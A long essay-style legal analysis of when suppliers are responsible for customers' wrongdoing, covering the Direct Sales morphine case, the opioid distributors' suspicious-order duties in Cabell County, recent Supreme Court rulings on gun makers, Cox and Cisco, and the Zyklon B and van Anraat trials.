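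The company stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets and agreed to supply no more than 1,000 half-grain tablets per order form. Bransky had no legal power to demand this, and as far as he knew the company kept its word. But it still offered lots of 500 and 1,000 at a discount, when many competitors listed no more than 100. In 1940 the Bureau of Narcotics got the company to drop the discounts, but the company lowered its listed prices to match.

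### 180 times the normal amount

Tate had at first bought a variety of medicines from Direct Sales, but by the late 1930s he was ordering almost nothing except morphine. Between November 1937 and January 1940 he bought 79,000 half-grain tablets. We can compare that with Bransky's figure for an average doctor:

1. The 79,000 tablets contained 39,500 grains of morphine.
2. The period lasted 26 or 27 months, so Tate was buying about 18,000 grains a year.
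3. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, which is 100 grains.
4. Tate was therefore buying about 180 times as much as an average doctor needed.

In the second half of 1939, Tate received 5,000 to 6,000 tablets a month from Direct Sales, which supplied most, but apparently not all, of what he bought. At 6,000 tablets a month, he had enough for 400 average doses a day, or one for every fifth person in Calhoun Falls. An order of 1,000 half-grain tablets would have lasted an average doctor five years, and Tate placed five or six a month. Sometimes he mailed a new order before the last shipment had arrived.

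Nobody at the company ever met Tate, but all of this was in his orders. The company's president also testified that he knew Tate could lawfully dispose of the morphine only by giving it to his own patients. Wyche concluded that the company was "bound to know" Tate was breaking the law.

A jury convicted both Tate and Direct Sales of conspiring to violate the Act. Only the company appealed, and it lost in both the federal appeals court and the Supreme Court.

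### Why selling sugar was different

Direct Sales based its best argument on *United States v. Falcone* (1940). The defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers, and some of them knew where the goods were going. The government accused them of joining the distillers' conspiracy, but the Supreme Court sided with the sellers. Direct Sales argued that it had done nothing worse, and that at most it had made lawful sales to a customer it knew was breaking the law.

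Justice Rutledge, writing for the Supreme Court, read *Falcone* more narrowly than the company did. In that case, the government had tried to tie the sellers to a conspiracy among the distillers but had failed to prove that the sellers knew about any conspiracy. It had also conceded that no seller had a separate agreement with a distiller. (The Falcones themselves sold sugar to wholesalers, who resold it to the distillers.) In *Direct Sales*, the government alleged a direct agreement between the company and Tate.

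Rutledge also relied on the difference between sugar and morphine. Anyone could buy sugar, in any amount and for any reason, while morphine had no lawful use outside the regulated system. He compared this to the difference between hunting rifles and machine guns. A grocer who sells a hundred sacks of sugar to a stranger learns very little about what the buyer plans to do with it, because the stranger may own a bakery. An enormous order for morphine is much harder to explain, because its lawful uses are few and well known. Rutledge wrote that large quantities, high-pressure selling and abnormal increases in a customer's orders can be conclusive evidence that a seller of restricted goods knows the buyer is breaking the law, even though the same facts might mean nothing when the goods are unrestricted.

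Sellers of restricted goods usually cite the restrictions as a reason to trust their customers, since the government has already chosen who may buy. Rutledge treated the restrictions as a reason to be alert as well. These views are compatible, because registration makes it less likely that a given doctor is supplying addicts but doesn't explain why a small-town doctor would need 400 doses of morphine a day.

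### What the discounts proved

Knowledge alone wasn't enough to convict the company. A conspiracy requires an agreement, so the government had to show that Direct Sales meant to help Tate break the law. There was no written agreement, but Rutledge found evidence of that intent in the way the company sold its morphine.

Rutledge argued that advertising and discounts can do little to increase the lawful demand for opiates, so their main effect is to increase the illegal demand. Cheaper sugar may lead people to bake more cakes, but cheaper morphine doesn't increase the number of patients who need it. The argument is weaker when applied to a single company, which can also use low prices to win lawful customers, such as honest country doctors, from competitors. But competition for those customers doesn't explain why the company kept encouraging Tate, who was already buying far more than he could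 lawfully use.

One exchange with Tate was especially damaging to the company. In June 1939 he ordered 1,000 half-grain tablets and 100 quarter-grain tablets on one form, which exceeded the limit the company had agreed with Bransky. The company sent the 1,000 and told him by letter to order the other 100 on a separate form. It attached a red sticker to the letter suggesting that he anticipate his future needs and take advantage of the discounts. Three days later he ordered another 1,000. In the thirty days after the letter he ordered 6,000, which was 1,000 more than in any other such period. By telling Tate to use a separate form, the company showed him how to get around a limit meant to reduce the amount of morphine going to doctors, although a clerk might have written the letter just to keep the paperwork in order.

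Rutledge added that the company had a "stake in the venture", meaning profits that it knew could come only from encouraging Tate's illegal business. American courts had disagreed about whether a seller needs such a stake to be guilty. In *Backun* (1940), a case about stolen silverware, the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had said that an accessory's guilt depends on helping the criminal, not on having a stake in the crime. Rutledge said that a stake might not be essential but was relevant. He can't have meant ordinary profit, since every seller has that. Tate's account was different because hardly any of his orders could have been for a lawful practice. Narcotics brought in only about 15% of the company's revenue, so it could probably have dropped customers like Tate without much trouble.

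### The order form as a shield

The company also argued that the law protected it, because both it and Tate were registered and it had a signed official form for every sale. As Rutledge described the argument, the form gave the company "complete immunity", whatever the doctor did with the drugs. Rutledge rejected this conclusive version of the legitimate-customer defense because it would protect even a wholesaler who signed a contract with a doctor to supply morphine for illegal resale, as long as the doctor filled in the right forms. He found nothing in the Act to suggest that Congress had intended this.

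Rutledge accepted that the form would have protected the company if not for its excesses. A wholesaler that filled a modest order from a registered doctor would not have been liable. The ruling therefore left sellers with something like the presumptive version of the defense.

### How much room passive sellers have

Footnote 8 of the opinion limits the ruling considerably. Rutledge wrote that a seller might not be a conspirator if it makes only occasional sales and is merely indifferent to what the buyer intends. He added that there may be "a fairly broad latitude of immunity" even for regular sales made with strong suspicion or knowledge of the buyer's wrongdoing, provided the seller does nothing to stimulate the sales.

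So Direct Sales might have escaped conviction if it had supplied Tate for years, knowing exactly what he did with the morphine, but had never sent him a catalog or offered him a discount. This surprising result applies only to conspiracy, which requires an agreement, and a passive seller might still be guilty of another offense. The footnote also does not address moral blame. On Lepora and Goodin's scale of complicity, the passive wholesaler would know as much as Direct Sales did and supply Tate with as much morphine. It would share less of his purpose, which matters but does not make it innocent.

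### The duty to stop suspicious orders

The Controlled Substances Act, which now governs the drug trade, imposes a duty on suppliers even if they conspire with no one. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) enforces the Act. In *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025), Keenan explains for the Fourth Circuit what distributors must do beyond checking registration.

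Before accepting a pharmacy as a customer, a distributor must assess whether the pharmacy follows the rules. It must then run a system for spotting suspicious orders. Under the regulations, an order is suspicious if it is unusually large, departs substantially from the normal pattern or comes unusually often. The distributor must report such an order to the DEA. It can then either refuse to ship the drugs or investigate and ship them only if it determines they are unlikely to reach illegal channels.

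The DEA depends on these reports because it can't inspect every pharmacy closely, and because its investigators can combine information from many suppliers. A pharmacy that splits its purchases among three distributors may look normal to each of them. Esvelt raised the same problem about DNA orders.

The tests for a suspicious order resemble the facts that counted against Direct Sales. But Direct Sales was guilty because of what it knew and did, while a modern distributor can break the rules just by failing to check for suspicious orders. Rutledge had said that the law of conspiracy tolerates "a considerable degree of carelessness" in casual sales, but the suspicious-order rules allow much less.

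### Three distributors in West Virginia

In 2017, Cabell County in West Virginia and its largest city, Huntington, sued AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, which together distributed 90% of the opioids in the United States. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge rules for drug distributors in opioid trial*, the three had distributed 81 million prescription painkillers in the county over eight years. By 2017, more than a tenth of the people in the county and city were or had been addicted to opioids. Opioid-related overdoses killed 1,002 people in the county between 2001 and 2018.

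The county and city accused the distributors of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, in this case public health. Because this was a civil claim, they didn't have to prove that the distributors had committed a crime or wanted anyone to become addicted. They asked for about $2.5 billion to pay for treatment, prevention and related programs over at least 15 years.

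Judge David Faber heard 70 witnesses in 2021, without a jury, and ruled for the distributors in July 2022. He held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of prescription drugs, and that in any case the distributors had behaved reasonably. He found that they had vetted and visited their pharmacies, supplied none that were illicit, and blocked every order they identified as suspicious. As Faber read the law, they only had to guard against supplying pharmacies that were in effect "adjuncts of the illicit market".

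Faber also concluded that the distributors had not caused the harm. Doctors decided how many opioids to prescribe, and by his account 99% of them acted in good faith. Pharmacists filled the prescriptions, and other people diverted some of the pills. He treated all of these as intervening acts that the distributors did not control.

AmerisourceBergen welcomed the judgment, saying it struck down the idea that supplying government-approved drugs to licensed health care providers could be a public nuisance (Insurance Journal, 2022). This statement combines the legitimate-customer defense with the argument that the government had approved the drugs.

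### What the appeals court saw in the records

The Fourth Circuit unanimously vacated the judgment in October 2025. West Virginia's highest court had declined to say whether the state's nuisance law covered opioid distribution, so the federal judges had to predict how it would rule. They predicted it would find that the law did. They also held that the remedy could include money to repair the harm.

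Keenan found a more basic mistake in Faber's account of the distributors' duty. Faber had considered whether the pharmacies were legitimate, but the regulations require distributors to examine every order, even one from a legitimate pharmacy. Keenan pointed out that much of the damage has already happened by the time a pharmacy is practically part of the illegal market.

Keenan then turned to evidence that Faber had mostly not addressed. Each distributor set a monthly limit for each pharmacy and held any order that reached it for review. AmerisourceBergen set the limit at three times a pharmacy's average monthly orders over the previous four months. Such a limit can rise along with the orders it is supposed to control. Suppose a pharmacy orders 100 bottles in January, 150 in February, 225 in March and 338 in April. The average is about 203, so the limit for May is about 610, and the pharmacy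 can order 507 bottles without being held for review. If the distributor recalculates the limit every month, the pharmacy can increase its orders by half each month without ever reaching it. After a year, its monthly orders would be about 130 times as large. The distributors had shown their monitoring programs to the DEA, which did not object to the design but never endorsed a formula.

The distributors also raised limits for particular pharmacies. AmerisourceBergen adjusted one pharmacy's limit because opioids were its "primary business", and less than a year later the DEA blocked that pharmacy from buying opioids. McKesson appears to have raised another pharmacy's limit by about 30% because it was aggressively marketing its opioid business to doctors. Some McKesson employees called such increases "almost automatic", although the company had tightened its procedures by 2013. An AmerisourceBergen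 employee warned certain pharmacies that they were close to their limits, so that they could request an increase and avoid having their orders reported. These warnings were uncomfortably similar to the letter instructing Tate to use another form.

When orders did exceed the limit, the distributors seldom reported them. Between 2007 and 2011, AmerisourceBergen logged 775 such orders from one pharmacy in Cabell County and reported 16 of them, or about 2%, to the DEA. The other 759 may have had innocent explanations, since reviews are meant to clear false alarms. Cardinal's employees described quite thorough reviews at their own company. But a judge would have to examine what the reviewers did before concluding that the system worked.

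Keenan also rejected Faber's reasoning about causes. Under West Virginia law, another person's later act does not excuse someone whose negligence contributes to a harm if that act was reasonably foreseeable. This is close to Feinberg's view that an expectable act does little to break the chain of causation. The distributors had access to data they could have used to identify the heaviest prescribers. In a given year, the top 1% of prescribers in Cabell County accounted for more than 40% of the opioid pills. One of them, Deleno Webb, prescribed over 14 million pills between 1997 and 2017, or roughly 1,900 a day. A pharmacy had emailed AmerisourceBergen a list of frequent prescribers of "troublesome drugs" that included Webb and another doctor, Philip Fisher.

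These numbers make Faber's 99% less reassuring. Even if 99% of doctors were acting in good faith, the remaining 1% could have written a large share of the prescriptions. Heavy prescribers aren't necessarily dishonest, since a cancer specialist will prescribe far more opioids than a dermatologist. But Webb and Fisher both eventually lost their medical licenses for excessive prescribing.

The Fourth Circuit sent the case back to Faber to decide again, using the correct account of the distributors' duties. It did not itself find the distributors liable.

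### The distributors' reply and the second judgment

The distributors argued that the correction changed nothing. According to Mealey's *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand* (2026), they told Faber in January 2026 that the appeals court had left his factual findings and his judgments about witnesses in place. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Paul Farrell, replied at a hearing in May that Faber had made those findings under the wrong standard. AmerisourceBergen's lawyer, Robert Nicholas, said that "high prescribing is not evidence of wrongdoing".

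In November 2026 Faber ruled for the distributors again, in a 243-page decision. He found that overprescribing had driven the volume of opioids, and that the plaintiffs had no competent evidence that illegal prescribing was responsible. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Judge rules against Cabell-Huntington again in lawsuit against Big 3 opioid distributors* that Faber wrote that most doctors had followed the medical standards of the time, which had come to favor more opioids for pain. Pharmacists ordered enough to fill the prescriptions, and the distributors saw only the bulk orders. Faber thought the plaintiffs' case amounted to the claim that the volume was unreasonable in itself, and he did not see how filling such orders could be unreasonable if doctors had written the prescriptions in good faith.

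Farrell told Jenkins that the plaintiffs would appeal. But West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Huntington, Cabell Settle Opioid Lawsuit With 2 Distributors* (2026) reports that by early December the county and city had settled with Cardinal Health and McKesson for $38 million. That is about 1.5% of what the plaintiffs had originally sought. AmerisourceBergen, now called Cencora, is the remaining defendant. The three distributors had earlier agreed to pay up to $21 billion to settle thousands of similar claims nationwide, but Carrier Management (2025) reported that West Virginia's communities had stayed out in the hope of recovering more.

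Faber's argument is strong. The suspicious-order rules exist to prevent diversion. If most of the harm came from patients taking pills that their doctors had prescribed in good faith, rather than from diversion, a distributor that stopped every suspicious order might have prevented only a small part of it. The plaintiffs also had trouble showing which orders the distributors should have stopped. Their expert, former DEA investigator James Rafalski, offered six alternative formulas at trial, and Faber found none of them convincing. Without a credible count of such orders, it is hard to say how much addiction the distributors could have prevented.

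But this argument is stronger on causation than on conduct. It doesn't explain why an employee would help pharmacies keep their orders from being reported. A distributor can deserve blame for failing in its duty even if it didn't cause most of an epidemic and owes the county nothing.

### What counts as an unusual order

Direct Sales lost even though its buyer, Tate, was registered, because his orders were much better evidence of what he was doing than his registration was. The Fourth Circuit applied the same reasoning to pharmacies that nobody had shown to be illicit. Even Faber relied on both the distributors' monitoring and the pharmacies' good standing. A buyer's approved status therefore counts in the seller's favor, but what the seller sees in the orders can outweigh it.

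But a seller must know what is normal to recognize an unusual order. Bransky supplied the normal figure in 1936, and no honest medical practice could have explained orders 180 times as large. In West Virginia, the normal amount was rising because doctors across the county were prescribing more. A distributor that compared a pharmacy with its own past orders, or with other pharmacies of its size, could have found nothing odd even while the whole county received far too many pills. To notice the excess, the distributor would have had to look beyond individual customers and compare the county's total with what its patients could plausibly need.

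## Court rulings on guns, internet service, surveillance equipment and poison gas

Federal rules require drug distributors to look for suspicious orders. Most sellers have no such duty, so a victim who wants to hold one responsible usually has to prove that the seller helped the wrongdoer, and courts disagree about what counts as helping. In 2025 and 2026, suppliers won all three cases of this kind that the US Supreme Court decided, which were about guns, internet service and surveillance equipment. Two older criminal trials in Europe, over poison gas and its ingredients, ended in convictions, although the buyers in both were official state bodies.

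### Mexico's suit against the gun makers

American gun makers sell mostly to distributors, who sell to licensed dealers. Some of those dealers sell illegally to people who smuggle the guns to Mexican drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico sued seven manufacturers and a distributor over the resulting violence. According to Celis (2025), Mexico's basic theory was that the companies had failed to take reasonable care to prevent trafficking.

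The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, a federal law from 2005, blocks most suits against gun companies over someone else's misuse of a gun. It makes an exception when a company knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of firearms and that violation caused the harm. To use the exception, Mexico had to allege more than carelessness, so it claimed that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

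The Court voted 9–0 in June 2025 that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor later summarized the reasoning in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). The Court had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But people aid and abet a crime only if they take part in it and try to make it succeed. Mexico had identified no particular illegal sales but had accused every manufacturer of helping some number of unnamed rogue dealers, and the Court required an accusation that broad to include "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". The manufacturers had treated rogue dealers no differently from honest ones, and they sold through distributors they didn't control.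 Mexico also had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew, or could find out, which dealers were supplying the cartels.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote in the Court's opinion that a manufacturer is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make obey the law (Reason, 2025). Noel Francisco, who argued the case for Smith & Wesson, said in a press statement carried by the ABA Journal that the company was "not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product to hurt people". The word "legally" matters because the Court did not consider whether the manufacturers had been careless, and the 2005 law would have protected them from most claims of carelessness anyway.

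The ruling also leaves room for a more specific suit. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* reports that the industry did not get complete protection. A manufacturer that kept supplying a dealer after learning that the dealer armed the cartels would have a much weaker defense. The Court also did not decide whether the manufacturers' conduct was connected closely enough to the violence to count as its cause, according to TLBlog's *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*.

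### A billion dollars for other people's downloads

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, knew much more about its customers than the gun makers, who didn't know which dealers were breaking the law. Sony and other music companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to trace illegal file-sharing to particular internet connections. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, or more than 200 a day.

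Cox's contracts banned copyright infringement. Cox said it warned a subscriber after the second notice, suspended service after further ones, and considered ending it after thirteen. During the period in dispute, it permanently cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited remarks by Cox employees who did not want to lose subscribers' payments. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified to it. Both sides could be right, since most people may stop after a warning. But the disconnections for nonpayment show that Cox could easily cut off customers when it wanted to.

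A jury found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or about $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit threw out the amount but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. It reasoned that a company is liable if it supplies a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe.

The Supreme Court reversed in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable on this basis only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways:

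1. The provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it. In *Grokster* (2005), for example, software companies had promoted their file-sharing programs as tools for copying music and films illegally.
2. The provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony itself had escaped liability in 1984 because people could use its Betamax video recorder lawfully, to record a program and watch it later.

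Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, at least officially, and people use the internet for countless lawful purposes.

Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas's test was far too generous to providers. She imagined a customer who tells a store that he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under Thomas's test, the store could sell him one without risking liability. Sotomayor would have let courts infer intent when a supplier is practically certain that a particular person will do wrong and supplies that person anyway. If someone hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, a court could treat the giver as intending the shooting, even if the giver would rather it didn't happen.

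On her view, Cox lacked that kind of knowledge. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who might be a teenager in the house or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were universities, hospitals and smaller internet providers, with hundreds or thousands of users sharing one connection. This is a good defense for Cox, but it would be much less useful to a supplier with a few large customers whose activities it could easily identify.

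Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, write that Thomas's opinion "mangles the ordinary meaning of 'intent'", but they warn critics not to let the details obscure the larger picture. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, writes that the Court has apparently discarded an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. According to the ABA Journal, Cox said the ruling showed that internet providers are "not copyright police", while the record industry's trade association said Cox had "knowingly facilitated theft".

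The ruling applies to copyright and doesn't set the test for helping a murderer or a terrorist. Congress has not written a general rule about helping others infringe copyright, and Thomas was reluctant to extend the rules that earlier courts had made. The Court also declined to review vicarious liability, a separate theory that applies to a company that profits directly from infringement and can supervise it. The Fourth Circuit had already rejected that theory in Cox's case. Within copyright, though, the decision is broad. Ronald Mann, writing for SCOTUSblog, concludes that music and film companies will not succeed by suing internet providers.

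### Surveillance equipment for the Chinese authorities

The plaintiffs in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) allege that Cisco tailored its product to the wrongs its buyer committed against them. They are practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement whose organizations China outlawed in 1999, and relatives of practitioners who disappeared. Sotomayor's dissent sets out their allegations, which no court has tried.

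According to the plaintiffs, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national system for tracking Falun Gong members online but lacked the engineers to build it, so it invited American technology companies to submit designs. Cisco's executives met Chinese leaders and expressed support for the project's aims. In brochures at trade shows, the company described its services as useful for the "douzheng" of Falun Gong, a word for the Party's violent campaigns against its enemies. Cisco won contracts, and its engineers in California helped build a system that identified individual practitioners from patterns in their internet activity. Officials then used its information to arrest and torture people, including by threatening their relatives.

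If this is true, Cisco was much more closely involved than an ordinary seller, because it advertised its services for persecution and adapted the system to carry it out. On Kutz's account of complicity, that would probably make Cisco a participant in the wrong.

The Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in June 2026 without deciding whether the allegations were true. The plaintiffs had sued mainly under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners over violations of international law but doesn't itself give anyone the right to sue. In a 2004 case called *Sosa*, the Court had held that judges could recognize such rights themselves in a few situations. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, ruled that they could no longer do so. She argued that creating rights to sue is Congress's job, and that suits over foreign atrocities tend to interfere with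 foreign policy. She left alone three old categories, which cover piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct.

Barrett's reasoning did not depend on Cisco being a supplier. If nobody has a right to sue over torture under the 1789 statute, nobody can use it to sue either a torturer or someone who helps one. In July 2026, a contractor called CACI relied on the decision in a case that isn't about selling goods, asking an appeals court to throw out a judgment over the abuse of detainees in Iraq (CACI, 2026). The judgment had held CACI liable because its employees allegedly conspired with the soldiers who abused the detainees.

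One plaintiff, a US citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" them to torture. Eight justices agreed that this does not cover people who merely aid and abet torture. Sotomayor disagreed because she thought "subjects" would naturally include a company that equips a torture chamber, or an informant whose tips let the torturer exploit a victim's weaknesses.

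Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined most of the rest of her dissent. She accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it. She also doubted the suit would harm relations with China, since Congress and several administrations had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the case. A study had counted only about 300 suits under the statute by 2022, 52 of them successful, so judges had not been reckless. Barrett replied that the Constitution required "greater judicial humility" about foreign affairs.

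In the Supreme Court, Cisco did not dispute that international law forbids aiding and abetting torture. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group that backed the company, calls the ruling a victory. It describes the sale differently from the plaintiffs, stressing that Cisco lawfully sold networking equipment to Chinese law enforcement, as Commerce Department regulations permitted. Barrett did not rely on that argument, though it may be a good one about export law, so the case is not a precedent for the view that a lawful sale to a government clears the seller.

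### Poison gas for the SS

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg pest-control firm, Tesch & Stabenow, which sold the gas Zyklon B and taught people to use it. Zyklon B was almost pure prussic acid. It was ordinarily used to kill lice, which spread typhus, and both the German army and the SS, the Nazi organization that ran the concentration camps, bought it for that purpose. The SS also used it to murder people. About 1.1 million people died at Auschwitz, most of them in its gas chambers.

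In March 1946 a British military court tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, a trial report prepared for the United Nations War Crimes Commission, they were charged with supplying gas for killing Allied prisoners, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The prosecutor did not have to show that they wanted anyone killed.

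Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a product with legitimate uses could not be a war crime, even if Tesch had known something about the killing. He also suggested that the gas at Auschwitz might have come from another firm. This was hard to reconcile with *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, in which Tesch swore that his firm had the sole right to supply Zyklon B east of the Elbe.

The evidence about what Tesch knew came mainly from his own staff. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, said he had read a report of a business trip in 1942 in which army leaders told Tesch of a plan to kill Jews with prussic acid. According to Sehm, Tesch proposed using the same method as for vermin and offered to train the SS. Anna Uenzelmann, a stenographer, remembered Tesch telling her that the gas was being used on human beings, and said he seemed as shocked as she was. Tesch denied both accounts. Sehm's account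 would mean that Tesch promoted the killing, whereas Uenzelmann's alone would mean that he kept selling the gas despite his shock at how it was used.

The prosecutor also pointed to the size of the orders. By early 1944 Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons of gas a month. Weinbacher's lawyer answered that killing insects takes far more gas than killing people, so even half a million murders would barely have increased the orders. If so, the quantities were much weaker evidence than Tate's morphine orders had been, because a large camp could have had an innocent reason to buy that much.

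No witness gave direct evidence that Weinbacher knew about the murders. The case against him rested on his position at the firm. He ran it when Tesch was away, which could be 200 days a year, had access to its books and travel reports, and earned a commission on its profits. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said the prosecution was relying on "the general atmosphere and conditions of the firm itself". The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and both were hanged. The evidence against Weinbacher, at least, seems weak for a death sentence, even if he very likely did know.

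Drosihn had visited several camps to inspect delousing chambers, and he testified that he had told Tesch he saw things there that were contrary to human dignity. But he had no part in the firm's sales. The judge advocate told the court that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the supply of gas, he could not be guilty, whatever he knew. The court acquitted him without explaining whether it doubted his knowledge or his power over the sales.

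### Mustard gas ingredients for Iraq

In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,000 tons of thiodiglycol. Manufacturers use it in dyes and inks, but it is also a main ingredient of mustard gas. Iraq was then at war with Iran and used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and later against its own Kurdish population.

Van Anraat said he believed the chemical was for the textile industry. That was hard to believe, since UN experts had confirmed in 1984 that mustard gas was being used against Iranian troops, and he kept selling the chemical for years afterwards. In 2005 a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court cut it by six months because the case had taken so long.

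The appeal court found that van Anraat knew Iraq would, in the ordinary course of events, turn the chemical into gas and use it in attacks. The prosecutors did not have to prove that he wanted anyone gassed. But the courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecutors had not shown that he knew of any plan to destroy the Kurds as a group. So he had to know what kind of crime he was assisting, and it wasn't enough that the Iraqi government was plainly capable of atrocities.

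### How much the suppliers had to know

| Case | Good | Buyer | Knowledge | Active promotion | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Smith & Wesson* | Guns | Distributors, who sold to licensed dealers | That some dealers broke the law, but not which | Mexico alleged it; the Court found no culpable assistance | Suit barred |
| *Cox* | Internet service | Homes, institutions and smaller providers | Which connections infringed, but not who used them | None; Cox sent warnings | Not liable for contributing |
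| *Cisco* | Surveillance system | Chinese authorities | Allegedly, that officials would use it to persecute Falun Gong | Allegedly marketed and designed for that purpose | No right to sue; facts never tried |
| Zyklon B | Poison gas | The SS | Tesch and Weinbacher knew of the killing, the court found | Disputed evidence that Tesch proposed the method | Two executed; Drosihn acquitted |
| Van Anraat | Mustard gas ingredient | Iraqi government | That Iraq would make gas and attack with it | Not needed for conviction | 16½ years in prison |

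The buyer's standing explains very little of the difference between these rulings. Tesch's customer was an SS garrison, which was more official than an ordinary internet user, but this did not help him in court. The supplier's knowledge explains more. Van Anraat knew what one particular customer would do, while the gun makers knew only that unidentified people further down the supply chain would break the law, as almost anyone who sells enough kitchen knives knows.

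But knowledge doesn't explain everything, since under Thomas's test an internet provider would not be liable for contributing to infringement even if it knew for certain that a particular customer was infringing. Some of the remaining difference is surely about the seriousness of the wrong. It is reasonable to expect a supplier to stop supplying on much less evidence when a customer may be gassing people than when a family may be sharing songs. The rest depends on which law applied. The Falun Gong practitioners' allegations against Cisco, if proved, would probably have met the British court's 1946 standard of knowledge, but that court was applying the laws of war in a criminal trial, while the practitioners needed a right to sue for money in the United States.

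### Why courts keep liability narrow

The Zyklon B trial may make the case for protecting suppliers look weaker than it is. Someone supplied almost everything a criminal uses, including ordinary goods such as food and shoes. The Washington Legal Foundation, which also supported the gun makers, argues in *In WLF Victory, Supreme Court Clarifies Limits of Aiding-and-Abetting Liability* (2025) that aiding and abetting takes more than "the routine sale of a legal product". If routine sales were enough, suppliers would have to investigate all their customers or stop serving any who seemed risky.

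Large damages make this worse. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes. Suppose a household pays Cox $1,000 a year, and Cox thinks there is a 1% chance that keeping the household connected will make it liable for the maximum damages on one song. The expected cost is $1,500, so Cox would save money by disconnecting everyone in the house. A dormitory or hospital would look even riskier because so many people share the connection, and Cox would owe nothing to a patient who lost service without having infringed.

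Legislatures can also set limits that judges can't easily design. In 1998 Congress protected internet providers that adopt and reasonably carry out a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. This gave providers a reason to make some effort without requiring them to stop every infringement. Sotomayor objected that the protection has no purpose after *Cox*, since a provider that does nothing about infringement no longer needs it, and Cox's lawyer conceded this at the hearing. A drawback of narrow liability is that a supplier that can't lose in court has one less reason to act on what it knows.

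### Winning in court and being innocent

These arguments are about when courts should make suppliers pay or send them to prison. They give much less support to the claim that a supplier did nothing wrong. Blaming a company doesn't bankrupt it or cut off a hospital's internet. Blame also comes in degrees, while a court usually has to find a company either liable or not. So it makes sense to set a higher threshold for liability than for blame.

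A supplier can also win for reasons unrelated to blame. The plaintiff may have no right to sue, as in *Cisco*, or a statute may shield the industry, as the 2005 law shields gun makers. The evidence may have disappeared. But a legal defense can also be a moral excuse, as it would be if the gun makers really couldn't find out which dealers supplied the cartels. That excuse would be weak if they could have required distributors to tell them and preferred not to ask.

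Liability also doesn't prove that a company behaved badly, because even a careful employer can be liable for a crash that its driver caused.

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court barred the Falun Gong plaintiffs from pursuing their suit against Cisco, which the Ninth Circuit had allowed to proceed. The decision did not make whatever Cisco's executives had known and done in China two decades earlier morally better or worse.

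## What arms companies answer when asked about end use

In George Bernard Shaw's play *Major Barbara*, first performed in 1905, the arms manufacturer Andrew Undershaft says the creed of his trade is "to give arms to all men who offer an honest price for them", burglars as well as policemen. He argues that good people who dislike what his other customers do can buy his weapons and fight back.

Undershaft would say the same about any customer, so he isn't using the legitimate-customer defense. Large arms companies rarely talk like that now. They defend their sales by pointing to recognized governments, export licences and checks on the buyer. This is an improvement, since a company that turns away burglars does less harm than one that doesn't. But a company that says it sells only to acceptable buyers can't answer as easily as Undershaft, because people can ask what makes a buyer acceptable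 and whether the company considers what the buyer will do with the weapons.

### Twelve questions for 22 companies

Amnesty International wrote to 22 arms companies in September and October 2018 to ask about end use, and described the results in *Outsourcing Responsibility* (2019). The companies included the nine largest in a ranking by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, along with smaller makers of armoured vehicles and guns. Most were American or Western European, but others were from Brazil, China, Israel and Russia.

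The letter contained 12 questions, mostly about what each company did independently of the government's licensing. They included whether the company assessed how armies at war used its products, what sources it relied on, and whether it had ever stopped supplying a customer because of its own analysis, when no law or embargo required it to.

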